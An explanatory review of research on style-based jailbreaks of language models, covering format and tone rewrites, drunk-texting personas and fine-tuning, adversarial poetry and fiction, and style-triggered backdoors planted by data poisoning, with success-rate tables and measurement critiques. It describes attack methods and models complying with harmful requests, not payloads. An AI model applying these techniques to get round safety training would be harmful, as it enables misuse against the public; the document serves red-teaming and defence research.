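# Writing style as an attack on language models, and the search for such attacks in a style subspace

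## What a stylistic instruction is and how attacks are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or defrauding someone. But a model that refuses a plainly worded request will sometimes answer if the user asks for a certain voice or format, or writes the request as a poem. Researchers have measured this effect since 2023. Some have also looked for writing style in the numbers a model computes as it reads, and used what they found to search for new attacks.

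### Request, answer and persona

A user can ask a harmless question plainly, such as "Why does the sea rise and fall twice a day?" The user can also add a stylistic instruction, which is a request about how the answer should read, such as "Answer as a numbered list, in short sentences." This changes the form of the answer but leaves the question plain. The user can also ask the question in verse: "Tell me, grey water climbing up the sand, / what draws you in, then hauls you from the land?" This is a styled request because the marked style is in the request itself, and a model may well reply in ordinary prose. It is also a genre rewrite because the whole text has become a poem.

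A persona, unlike a stylistic instruction, tells the model whom to play, as in "You are a retired harbour master. Why does the sea rise and fall twice a day?" The answer will probably include some harbour slang, so a persona tends to bring a style with it, but it also brings a character with opinions. In attacks, that character is usually one who ignores rules.

Studies of "style" differ in which of these they vary. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, work mostly with stylistic instructions. They split "create a list of healthy snacks" into a style pattern ("create a list of") and an intent ("healthy snacks"). Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, change the tone of the request, from polite to threatening, which they distinguish from persona attacks. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak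 Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put the request into verse. Despite its name, the "poems" attack that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested in *Jailbroken* has little in common with a harmful request in verse, because it asks for several harmless poems alongside an answer in prose.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

In refusal training, developers teach a model to either comply with a request or refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how this works at OpenAI and why it is brittle. They gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that asked more bluntly how to do it. This shows how much a model's response can depend on the way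 a request sounds, though it isn't a clean test of style because the blunt wording also hints at a different purpose.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, by rewarding answers for both safety and helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is scored on the answers it tries, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A fully helpful answer that clearly breaks the rules gets 1 × 0 = 0, while a safe answer that offers only general guidance might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Researchers measuring attacks may therefore see answers that are safe but aren't refusals.

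A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. In Wei and colleagues' set-up, the attacker takes a request the model would refuse and submits an altered version to get an answer to the original. The attacker has access only to the chat window, not to the model's internals.

### Judges and safety classifiers

Many products add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe. It can check the user's requests and block those it labels unsafe, or check the main model's answers and withhold those it labels unsafe. In a product with both checks, a harmful request has to get past the first classifier, the main model and the second classifier, but an experiment on the main model alone measures only whether the request gets past that model.

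Style also affects input and output classifiers differently. With a styled request, such as one written in verse, the input classifier has to process the verse, while the output classifier may receive plain prose. With a stylistic instruction, the request stays mostly plain and the unusual style appears in the answer.

A judge is the person or model that labels the answers afterwards so that researchers can score the experiment. It does not block answers, but the same software can be used for both blocking and judging. *D-Judge* (2026), for example, uses Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to score how harmful an answer looks.

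Judges differ widely in what they count as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand as refusals, harmful answers that stay on topic, or unclear cases. If a model answered a request about a bomb with instructions for a bath bomb, the answer would go in the last group. Panda and Rai had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 choose between "ethical" and "unethical", and compared its labels with those of two human raters on 400 answers. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a rubric that scores the answer regardless of whether the request was harmful. A disclaimer alone does not count as a refusal, and a third-person narrative that contains working instructions counts as harmful help. The rule about narratives matters for style attacks because a model asked for a story will give its help within the story.

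Counting every response that isn't a refusal as a success can greatly overstate how often an attack produces harmful content. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten open models on harmful requests in altered spelling or script, such as Arabic in Latin letters. The models did not refuse 82% of the requests whose meaning they could recover, but specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of items in any altered condition.

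### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests in plain words and gets 4 harmful answers, then sends the same 100 in some style and gets 40. The ASR rises from 4% to 40%, which is an increase of 36 percentage points, or tenfold.

The difference and the ratio behave differently. A rise from 40% to 76% is also 36 points, but the ratio is only 1.9. If the plain requests had produced 2 harmful answers instead of 4, the difference would rise only to 38 points, while the ratio would double to 20. Rates for plain requests are often close to zero, so a ratio can depend on two or three requests. It is safer to report both rates so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

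Because the same 100 requests are tested in both plain and styled wording, the researcher can also count how many went from failure to success. If the 40 styled successes include all 4 plain ones, the style succeeded on 36 of the 96 requests that had failed in plain wording, or 37.5%. Panda and Rai report a figure of this kind, the share of unsafe answers that the neutral wording had not already produced.

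*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two ASRs can be compared at all. One problem it raises is that different attacks may get different numbers of tries per request. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If a request has a chance *p* of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this is about 0.98. The 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack method had that many tries per request and the other had one.

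The same error can affect any study that tries many styles and counts a request as broken if one of them works. In the invented case above, eleven plain tries with a 4% chance each would succeed at least once about 36% of the time (1 − 0.96^11), nearly as often as the style did. This assumes that every request has the same chance, but real requests differ, which lowers the figure. A fair comparison gives the plain wording as many tries as the styled one.

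Chouldechova and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. They sent 160 requests with no attack and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had reached 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. Part of the 83% probably comes from the choice of requests, many of which were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. In that study, a single try without an attack succeeded on 31% to 52% of the set, depending on the model. A high success rate without an attack can therefore reflect harmless requests in the test set as well as weaknesses in the model.

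### Keeping the meaning fixed

A jump from 4 to 40 counts as an effect of style only if both sets of requests are for the same thing. The couplet about the sea is slightly vaguer than the plain question because it drops "twice a day". "The Moon's gravity" would answer the couplet, but the plain question also calls for an explanation of why there are two tides and not one. A rewrite can also be milder than the original, for example if it turns a request for instructions into a request for a description.

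Either change distorts the measurement of how well a style works. A model may answer a milder request because it contains less to refuse, and a lenient judge will record a success that the style did not cause. A vague request may instead draw a vague and harmless answer, which makes the style look weaker than it is. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding attacks, calls rewriting that distorts or weakens the original intent "semantic drift" and lists it among the main reasons attacks fail.

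To guard against drift, Xiao and colleagues had a model cut each request down to its intent by deleting words, never paraphrasing. They checked the results with an entailment model (one that predicts whether one text follows from another) and inspected 100 examples by hand. This left 2,134 pairs. The design is careful, but deletion can reduce a request to a topic. "Healthy snacks" doesn't ask for anything, so some of the difference within a pair may come from turning a topic into a request. They also ran a controlled experiment with synthetic style patterns and found the effect there too.

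Poems and changes of tone require rewriting, and deletion can't help. Panda and Rai instructed GPT-4.1 to change the style and keep the meaning, but an instruction is weaker than a check of the output. *D-Judge* uses a stricter check, though on answers, which requires the original and the rewrite to entail each other. "The Moon raises the tide twice a day" implies "the Moon raises the tide", but not the reverse, so the check would catch the lost detail. Even rewrites that passed this check could shift Llama Guard's harm score.

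### Earlier attacks and planted triggers

The first well-known jailbreaks by stylistic instruction are the "style injection" prompts in *Jailbroken*. One restricted the answer's punctuation and word choice, and the other asked for JSON, a data format. The idea was that models refuse in polished professional prose, which such instructions make hard to write. In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tested these prompts on 32 harmful requests, along with a control with no attack and several role-play prompts from a prompt-sharing site, including one called AIM.

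| Harmful, on-topic answers | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules on punctuation and words | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| JSON format | 34% | 9% | 28% |
| AIM role-play | 75% | 0% | 97% |

Each of the 32 requests is worth about 3 percentage points, so the large gaps are more informative than the small ones. AIM beat both stylistic instructions on GPT-4 but never worked on Claude v1.3, which still complied with a quarter of the requests under the rules on punctuation and words. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and that training evidently did not cover style. This is a good reason to keep personas in a separate column from stylistic instructions.

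Style had a longer history in attacks on text classifiers, the smaller models that sort reviews or flag hate speech. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) defined style as patterns of word choice and sentence structure independent of meaning, and used it in two ways. The first was to reword the input to an already trained classifier, in styles such as Shakespeare's or the Bible's, until the classifier made a mistake. This worked on over 90% of film-review sentences and on 31% to 59% of examples in a hate-speech dataset, depending on the classifier.

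Their second method was a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training. The attacker rewrites some training examples in a chosen style and gives them all the same false label. The trained model then behaves normally except on text in that style, which it gives the planted label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) developed the same idea because a style is harder to spot than an odd trigger word. Later studies applied style backdoors to models that generate text. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American Vernacular English as the trigger for toxic answers in small Llama models. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, planted style triggers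 in seven language models, including GPT and DeepSeek models.

To plant a trigger, an attacker must tamper with the training data, the model or its hidden instructions, and the trigger works only on the tampered model. Any user who can prompt a model can attempt a style jailbreak. Since no one has tampered with the model, any weakness the style exposes must come from ordinary training, and other models may share it.

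The distinction can be unclear in practice. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran restyled test sentences from a backdoor attack through classifiers that had no backdoor. These classifiers still assigned the attacker's label 79% to 91% of the time, compared with 90% to 98% for classifiers with the backdoor. The unfamiliar style caused some of this, but in some cases the rewriting had changed the sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label was now correct.

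## Experiments that ask for a voice, tone or format

### Format phrases already in the benchmarks

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of harmful requests. Many of these requests happen to ask for a list, an article or a tutorial, although nobody chose the phrases to test style. Xiao and colleagues used them to measure the effect of stylistic instructions. They sent each model the original request and a version without the phrase, and called the difference ASR inflation:

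ASR inflation = ASR with the format phrase − ASR without it

The name reflects a complaint about the benchmarks, whose published scores partly measure phrases that have nothing to do with the harm.

The 2,134 pairs come from seven benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, removed the phrases and judged the answers. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, gave much the same results when they replaced it as judges. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.77 and 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

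In the first version of the paper, 28 of 32 models had a higher ASR with the phrases than without them. In the version that Xiao and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, 32 of 36 did. The models in the first version are all open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and the newest date from early 2025. Mistral's models had the largest inflation, followed by OLMo and Qwen. Gemma and Llama models had little, and some of them gave fewer harmful answers with the phrases. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its inflation.

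In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues measured the size of the rise by adding each of six stylistic instructions to 50 harmful intents and averaging the change in ASR over the 36 models. Asking for Shakespearean English added 28.7 points, a news story 13.4, a poem 10.2, a legal document 5.1, code 3.5 and a list 1.5. With 50 intents, one extra harmful answer adds 2 points to a model's ASR, so the list instruction produced less than one per model on average. Shakespearean English raised the ASR of 31 models, and the legal document raised it for only 16.

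Shakespearean English also produced high absolute rates. A defence that the same researchers tested on the full set of requests cut the ASR for this style by 50.5 points on Qwen2.5 3B and 34 points on Llama 3.1 8B, so the original rates must have been at least 50.5% and 34%.

Longer format phrases produced slightly more inflation, but the correlation was only 0.13, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation between requests. The researchers also link inflation to the formats in a model's training data and to how strongly the model attends to the phrase.

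Some of the inflation probably comes from semantic drift, since some deletions removed part of the harmful task. In one AdvBench request, the deletion removed the request for a script, and a working script would do the harm. In a HarmBench request about a toxic chemical, the deletion removed the condition that the method need no special tools. The experiment with 50 intents avoids this problem by adding phrases instead of deleting them, but some of the phrases change what the model is asked to produce. For example, a news story about a burglary may not contain a method for committing one. Shakespearean English changes only the wording, so it is the cleanest of the six tests, and it also has the largest effect.

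### One request in eleven tones

Panda and Rai took 512 harmful requests from three benchmarks and restated each in 11 tones. They did not specify the form of the answer.

They produced every tone in two ways. The first used a template that added fixed text around the original request and left its wording unchanged. For the question about tides, a template for a curious tone might give "I've been wondering about this for ages. Why does the sea rise and fall twice a day?" In the second, GPT-4.1 rewrote the whole request, which might give "What is it that makes the sea come and go twice a day?"

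They tested 16 models with randomness turned off. Most were open models such as Llama and Qwen, and the set also included GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Averaging the published scores over the 16 models gives these ASRs:

| | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 5% | 32% | 10% |
| Templates | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Rewrites by GPT-4.1 | 29% | 49% | 36% |
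| Rewrites after neutralisation | 8% | 6% | 11% |

The largest rise was just over 57 points, on Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 7% on the original HarmBench requests to 64.5% on the rewrites. Rewrites usually beat templates, but templates did better in 9 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, six of them on JailbreakHub. Panda and Rai suggest that rewrites work better because they resemble ordinary writing, which makes them harder to tell from harmless requests.

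Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were more resistant. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 74% on the HarmBench rewrites, while the largest, with 72 billion, reached 7%. But the similarly large Llama 3.3 70B went from 10.5% to 63%. The abstract calls the weakness "scaling-resistant", which fits the Llama result much better than the Qwen one.

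The high figures almost certainly pool the 11 tones. HarmBench scores move in steps of half a point, or one request in 200, so each request seems to count once, as a success if any tone worked. The far lower scores for single tones confirm this. The pooled rate is the right measure for an attacker willing to try all 11 tones, but it overstates the effect of any one tone. With randomness off, repeating the original wording would produce the same answer, so a fair control would be 11 plainly worded paraphrases.

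The table below ranks the single tones by their HarmBench results, averaged over models. The last column counts only harmful answers to requests that had failed in their original wording.

| Tone | ASR | New successes |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 9.7% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| Desperate | 4.7% | 1.6% |
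| Angry | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Curious, fearful and compassionate requests also lead on MultiJail, so the top of the ranking looks fairly reliable. The original wording had an average success rate of 10.4% on HarmBench. If that average covers the same models and requests as the averages for the tones, only three tones beat the original wording, and the other eight lowered the success rate. The curious tone gained 9.0 points of new successes but lost about 5.6 points of old ones, for a net rise of 3.4. The angry tone gained 1.5 and lost 7.5. On JailbreakHub, every tone scored between 9.7% and 12.8%, far below the original wording's 32%. That benchmark draws on jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and rewriting probably removed some of the wording that made them work.

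The 57-point rise depends heavily on picking the best of 11 versions for each request. An attacker can do that easily, but a frightened or polite user who writes one message is not 57 points more likely to get a harmful answer.

GPT-4.1 matched the human raters' labels on 92.5% of the answers checked and missed 6% that the raters called unethical. All of the checked answers were to requests in their original wording, so the check gives little evidence about whether a request's tone affects GPT-4.1's labels.

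### Rewriting the input in a neutral style

Panda and Rai also tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 restates each request in a neutral tone, and tries to keep its meaning, before the target model sees it. On HarmBench this cut the average ASR of the rewrites from 36% to 11%, about the level of the original requests. The effect varied by model. ASR on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 64.5% to 21%, still three times the 7% for the original requests, while ASR on Grok 4 fell from 28.5% to 5.5%, below the original 14%.

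They read the drop as causal evidence that style drives the attacks. The HarmBench average fits that reading, but the JailbreakHub result doesn't fit well. Neutralisation cut the ASR on JailbreakHub from 49% to 6%, which is below the 32% measured before anyone added a tone. The rewriter must have removed something besides the added tone, such as jailbreak wording in the originals or part of the harmful content.

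The defence calls a second model for every message, which adds expense and delay. It could also worsen answers to harmless requests, an effect the experiment did not measure. For example, if a user writes in obvious grief to ask for help with a eulogy, a neutral version such as "Write a eulogy for a father" removes the signs of grief that a good answer would respond to.

Panda and Rai also did not test an attacker who knows about the rewriter and adapts. Such an attacker could ask for the answer in a particular style. A rewriter that preserves meaning has to keep a request like "Reply in Shakespearean English", because the style is part of what the user wants. The attacker could also search for wordings that still work after neutralisation, or address instructions to the rewriter, which is itself a language model.

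### Models that write like drunk people

A user can ask for a tone or format in a prompt. *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) compares three attacks that make a model write like a drunk person sending text messages. One is typed as a prompt, and the other two change the model.

The first method is a prompt that combines a persona with a stylistic instruction, telling the model to act as a drunk texter and make frequent spelling mistakes. The second is fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on new examples, in this case about 57,000 messages from a forum about drinking and a website of late-night texts. The third adds reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, rewarding output that a classifier labels as drunk. In the last two, the harmful request is written plainly and the style comes from training. An ordinary user of a chat assistant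 can use only the first.

The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark to five models, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The table has gaps for models they could not train in that way. For example, OpenAI's safety checks blocked the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5.

| ASR | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | – |
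| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 53% |

Prompting did best on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and fine-tuning did best on GPT-4 and Llama 2. Reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning on all three models trained both ways, even though the classifier rated the reinforcement learning versions as more drunk. This suggests that drunk style alone did not drive the harmful answers, since the versions rated more drunk would then have given more of them.

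The AIM persona, which had worked well on GPT-4 in 2023, scored 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in this comparison, while the drunk prompt still worked on all three. Developers may have trained their models against the best-known persona but not against less familiar ones.

The jailbreak tables have no column for plain requests to the unmodified models, so it is hard to tell how much the drunk style adds. The judge was also lenient, counting an answer as harmful if it gave some related information towards the user's goal, even if the information was unusable. Shetty and colleagues argue that incoherent answers should count because an attacker could have another model tidy them up. The judge and human raters agreed at 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale like Cohen's.

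Their control experiments are more informative. One prompt asked for a normal answer full of typing errors, with no drunk persona. It succeeded on 44% of requests on Llama 2, more than the drunk prompt's 31%, but on only 26% on GPT-3.5, where the drunk prompt reached 45%. Another control asked for a sober but uninhibited persona and succeeded on 17% of requests on Llama 2 and 35% on GPT-3.5.

The researchers also fine-tuned three models on everyday dialogue with typing errors added:

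| ASR after fine-tuning on | Dialogue with errors | Drunk messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 74% |

Shetty and colleagues conclude that drunk language works through a combination of surface errors and loosened inhibition, but their results support only a weaker claim. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so gaps of 11 to 13 points could be chance, and one of the three runs against their conclusion. Much of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the text is harmless, whatever its style, as Xiao and colleagues also found. Toxic messages in the training data don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers removed them, the ASR after fine-tuning rose on two models and fell slightly on the third.

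They also tested whether the drunk models kept secrets, using ConfAIde, a benchmark of short stories about private information. In its hardest part, one character learns another's secret in confidence, and the model must say whether sharing it is acceptable. Unmodified GPT-4 approved of sharing in 6% of cases. The drunk prompt raised this to 54% and fine-tuning to 75%. Markovic (2026) reported these figures in *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets*.

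The benchmark also measures how often the model's own answer reveals the secret. GPT-4's leakage rate was 100% before any change, 97% with the drunk prompt and 96% after fine-tuning. Drunk style therefore had little effect on leakage, though it did change GPT-4's judgment of whether revealing the secret was acceptable.

The other models don't follow one pattern. Mistral's approval rate rose from 10% to 78% with the prompt, stayed at 10% after fine-tuning and rose to 33% after reinforcement learning. Its leakage rose from 69% to 81% with the prompt but fell to 57% after fine-tuning and 50% after reinforcement learning. Both Llama models approved of telling the secret in every case before any changes, so their approval rates could not rise. The ranking of the three methods on jailbreaks therefore doesn't reliably predict their ranking on secrets, except on GPT-4, where fine-tuning ranked first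 on both jailbreaks and approval.

Shetty and colleagues also tested two defences that alter the input. In the first, GPT-4 paraphrased each prompt before the target model saw it. On Mistral, this only lowered the drunk prompt's ASR from 90% to 82%, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the instruction to act drunk. On the fine-tuned Mistral, it raised the ASR from 74% to 83%. Rewriting the request can't remove a style that is in the model's weights. The second defence, SmoothLLM, corrupts random parts of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. It cut the fine-tuned model's ASR from 74% to 14%, but didn't help against the drunk prompt, where the ASR was 93% with SmoothLLM and 90% without it.

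### Whether a tone is only style

A sceptic could object that a frightened request gives the model information about the user as well as having a different style. "How do I shut off the gas?" and "I'm scared, I can smell something, how do I shut off the gas?" call for different answers. On this view, the rise under a fearful tone may come from the model inferring, sensibly or not, who is asking and why.

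The objection holds for some of the tone rewrites. In an example that Panda and Rai print, the user originally asks how they could do something harmful, but in the fearful version asks how someone else might do it, and so sounds more like a worried bystander. A curious tone likewise suggests that the user wants to understand something rather than do it. Neutralisation can't resolve this, because removing the fear also removes whatever it implies about the user.

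Templates are a better test than rewrites because they leave the request unchanged. On Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the largest rise, templates reached 62% on HarmBench and rewrites 64.5%, so nearly all of the rise occurred without any rewording of the harmful request. Templates therefore rule out a changed request as the explanation, but not added information about the user, since a fearful template still indicates that the user is nervous.

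Speech allows a stricter test because a voice can change while the words stay the same. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) played 95 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, with one synthetic speaker saying them in several ways. A neutral voice got 4 harmful answers, an angry voice 35 and a panicked voice 38. Emotional wording in a flat voice got only 11. If the model were responding mainly to what it learned about the user, stating the emotion in words should have produced many more harmful answers.

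Fast speech got 32 harmful answers, almost as many as a panicked voice. Speaking quickly might suggest some urgency, but it is much weaker evidence of the speaker's state than audible panic. This suggests that the model handles unusual audio badly, rather than complying because the speaker sounds frightened.

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that included the same model, found no such effect. It tested ten audio models on 520 requests, keeping the words and speaker fixed while varying the voice across six emotions. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 1.54% of the neutral recordings and 1.47% of the fearful ones. Most differences across the ten models were small, and no emotion was the worst for every model. The clearest exception was MiniCPM-o 2.6, whose rate of unsafe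 answers rose from 3.3% with a neutral voice to 8.0% with an angry one, and to 16.9% when the anger was intense. The two studies used different synthetic voices, judges and sets of requests, and any of these could explain why a frightened voice made a large difference in one and none in the other. The audio evidence is too weak to decide the question for tone until someone repeats both studies on the same recordings.

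*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that changing one word in a harmful request, or adding one that suggests courage, made small open models refuse less often, although a single word gives a model very little information about the user. But swapping the word most likely to trigger a refusal raised the harmfulness of the answers by at most 0.04, so most of the lost refusals did not turn into useful help for an attacker.

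The result for Shakespearean English is the best reply to the sceptic, because it shows that a stylistic instruction can weaken refusals without a plausible story about the user. A request for that style reveals no fear or good purpose and doesn't change who is acting, yet the instruction added 28.7 points on average across 36 models. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the style from the effect of the story for fear, curiosity and compassion, the three tones that did best in text.

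## Experiments that rewrite the request as poetry or fiction

Rewriting a request in another genre changes it more than adding a phrase about tone or format does, and it tends to raise the attack success rate more. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, asking for the answer as a poem raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. Bisconti and colleagues put the request itself into verse and saw a rise of 35 points, though they used different models and requests.

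### Poems by hand and by machine

The poetry study, published in November 2025, reports two experiments on 25 models from nine companies. Most of its researchers work at Icaro Lab, part of the Italian company DEXAI, or at Sapienza University of Rome. For one experiment, they wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each poem sets a scene in metaphor and ends with a single explicit instruction. The harmless example they published describes a baker's oven and ends with a request for how to make a layer cake. The poems used in the experiment contained requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulating people, and AI systems that escape human control.

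The 25 models gave harmful answers to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20, and GPT-5 nano gave none. Each poem counts for 5 percentage points of a model's score, so small gaps between models mean little. GPT-5's 10% and GPT-5 mini's 5% differ by one poem. Success also varied widely with the poem's subject. A poem about code injection worked on 21 models, and one about psychological abuse worked on 6. The results for these poems don't include the same requests in prose, so they don't show whether verse raised the rate of harmful answers.

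The other experiment includes a prose comparison. A language model, following one standard set of instructions, turned 1,200 requests into verse. The requests came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Average ASR rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. The increase appeared in all twelve of the benchmark's hazard categories, ranging from 25 percentage points (sexual content) to 45 (privacy), so a gap in the safety training for one topic is an unlikely explanation.

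The abstract reports rates "up to 18 times higher" than in prose, which fits Qwen3-Max's rise from 2.9% to 55.4%. DeepSeek Chat V3.1 rose by more percentage points, from 8.8% to 76.7%, but its ratio is under 9 because it started higher. The ratio over all the models is about 5.

The word "universal" in the study's title is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers less often when requests were in verse (0.6%) than when they were in prose (2.3%). GPT-5 nano's rate rose only from 0.8% in prose to 1.5% in verse, and GPT-5 mini's from 2.2% to 3.7%.

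Several models that held up well against machine-made verse did much worse on the hand-written poems. The attack success rate rose from 10% to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 9% to 50% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, says the difference arises because people are still better poets than machines. He may be right, but the two sets of poems also contain different requests, and the gap between code injection and psychological abuse shows how much the subject can matter. A proper test would have people and a model write poems for the same requests.

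Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they could not understand the metaphors. The GPT-5 models fit this pattern on the 1,200 verses, with attack success rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1% from smallest to largest. Google's three Gemini 2.5 models do not, since their rates were all between 64% and 67%.

### Who scored the poems

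Three open-weight models labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. All three were also among the 25 models under test, so each helped to score its own answers. Human reviewers labelled a sample of 600 answers, but the study gives no figure for how often their labels matched those of the three models.

Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound because they used a conservative rubric. In their favour, their judges labelled answers to only 8% of the plain requests as harmful, compared with 20% in MLCommons' own evaluation. But the two evaluations used different labelling systems, and the researchers accept that the labels may not be equivalent. They also cite evidence that model judges tend to label too many answers as harmful, which could make their rates too high.

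Judge error alone is unlikely to explain a 35-point rise, because the same judges scored both conditions and would have had to make many more mistakes on answers to verse. The absolute rates are less certain than the rise.

### Tales that ask for interpretation

In January 2026 the same group moved from verse to fiction with *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes 40 hand-written cyberpunk stories, each with a harmful procedure in the plot. Each prompt follows the story with a request for a literary analysis in the manner of Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who broke folktales down into a fixed sequence of functions, such as the hero receiving guidance. In a harmless equivalent, an old sailor explains the tides to the hero and the model is asked what the hero learned, so a thorough analysis would have to explain the tides.

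The tales had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 71.3% across Gemini 3 Pro and the 25 models from the poetry study, ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. Resistance to poems did not carry over to the tales. GPT-5's ASR rose from 10% on the hand-written poems to 43% on the tales, and GPT-5 nano's rose from 0% to 38%. A few models had a lower ASR on the tales, such as DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, which fell from 95% to 70%. Tales about manipulation and cyberattacks nearly always worked, while those about weapons or loss of control worked about half the time.

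The study aimed to test whether the analysis task produces more harmful answers than the same request made directly or in ordinary fiction. It reports no results for either comparison, so the 71.3% figure doesn't show whether it does. The tables also contain some errors. Several are captioned as covering only the ten best prompts but show the same overall rate as all 40, and the safe and unsafe shares for Claude Opus 4.1 add up to only 90%. The figures are reliable enough to distinguish a model at 90% from one at 40%, but not to rank models a few points apart.

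The stories already contain part of the harmful procedure, so a model's response can be labeled unsafe for restating or expanding what the attacker supplied. Only the material the model adds would help an attacker, and the published rates don't separate it from the material the model repeats.

### Five rewrites of one benchmark

Icaro Lab then automated the approach. For *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 to rewrite AILuminate requests in five ways, each with its own interpretive task. Depending on the version, the model under test has to analyse a cyberpunk tale, restate bureaucratic language plainly, reconstruct the meaning of a fragmented text, resolve a theological debate, or psychoanalyse the author of a rambling memoir.

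The original requests had an attack success rate of 3.84% across 31 models. Rewriting them as a theological debate raised the rate the most, to 64.7%, while the memoir raised it the least, to 36.8%, nearly ten times the original rate.

The benchmark has two overall figures for the rewrites. The first, 55.75%, is the simple average of the 31 models' rates. The second, 55.14%, presumably pools all the answers, which gives less weight to models with fewer scored answers. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

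Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 15.6% and GPT-5.4 mini at 22.5%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 81%. Neither Claude 4.6 model gave any harmful answers to rewritten requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But across all models, this category had the highest rate of the benchmark's three broad risk categories, at 57.5%, because many other models answered over 70% of those requests.

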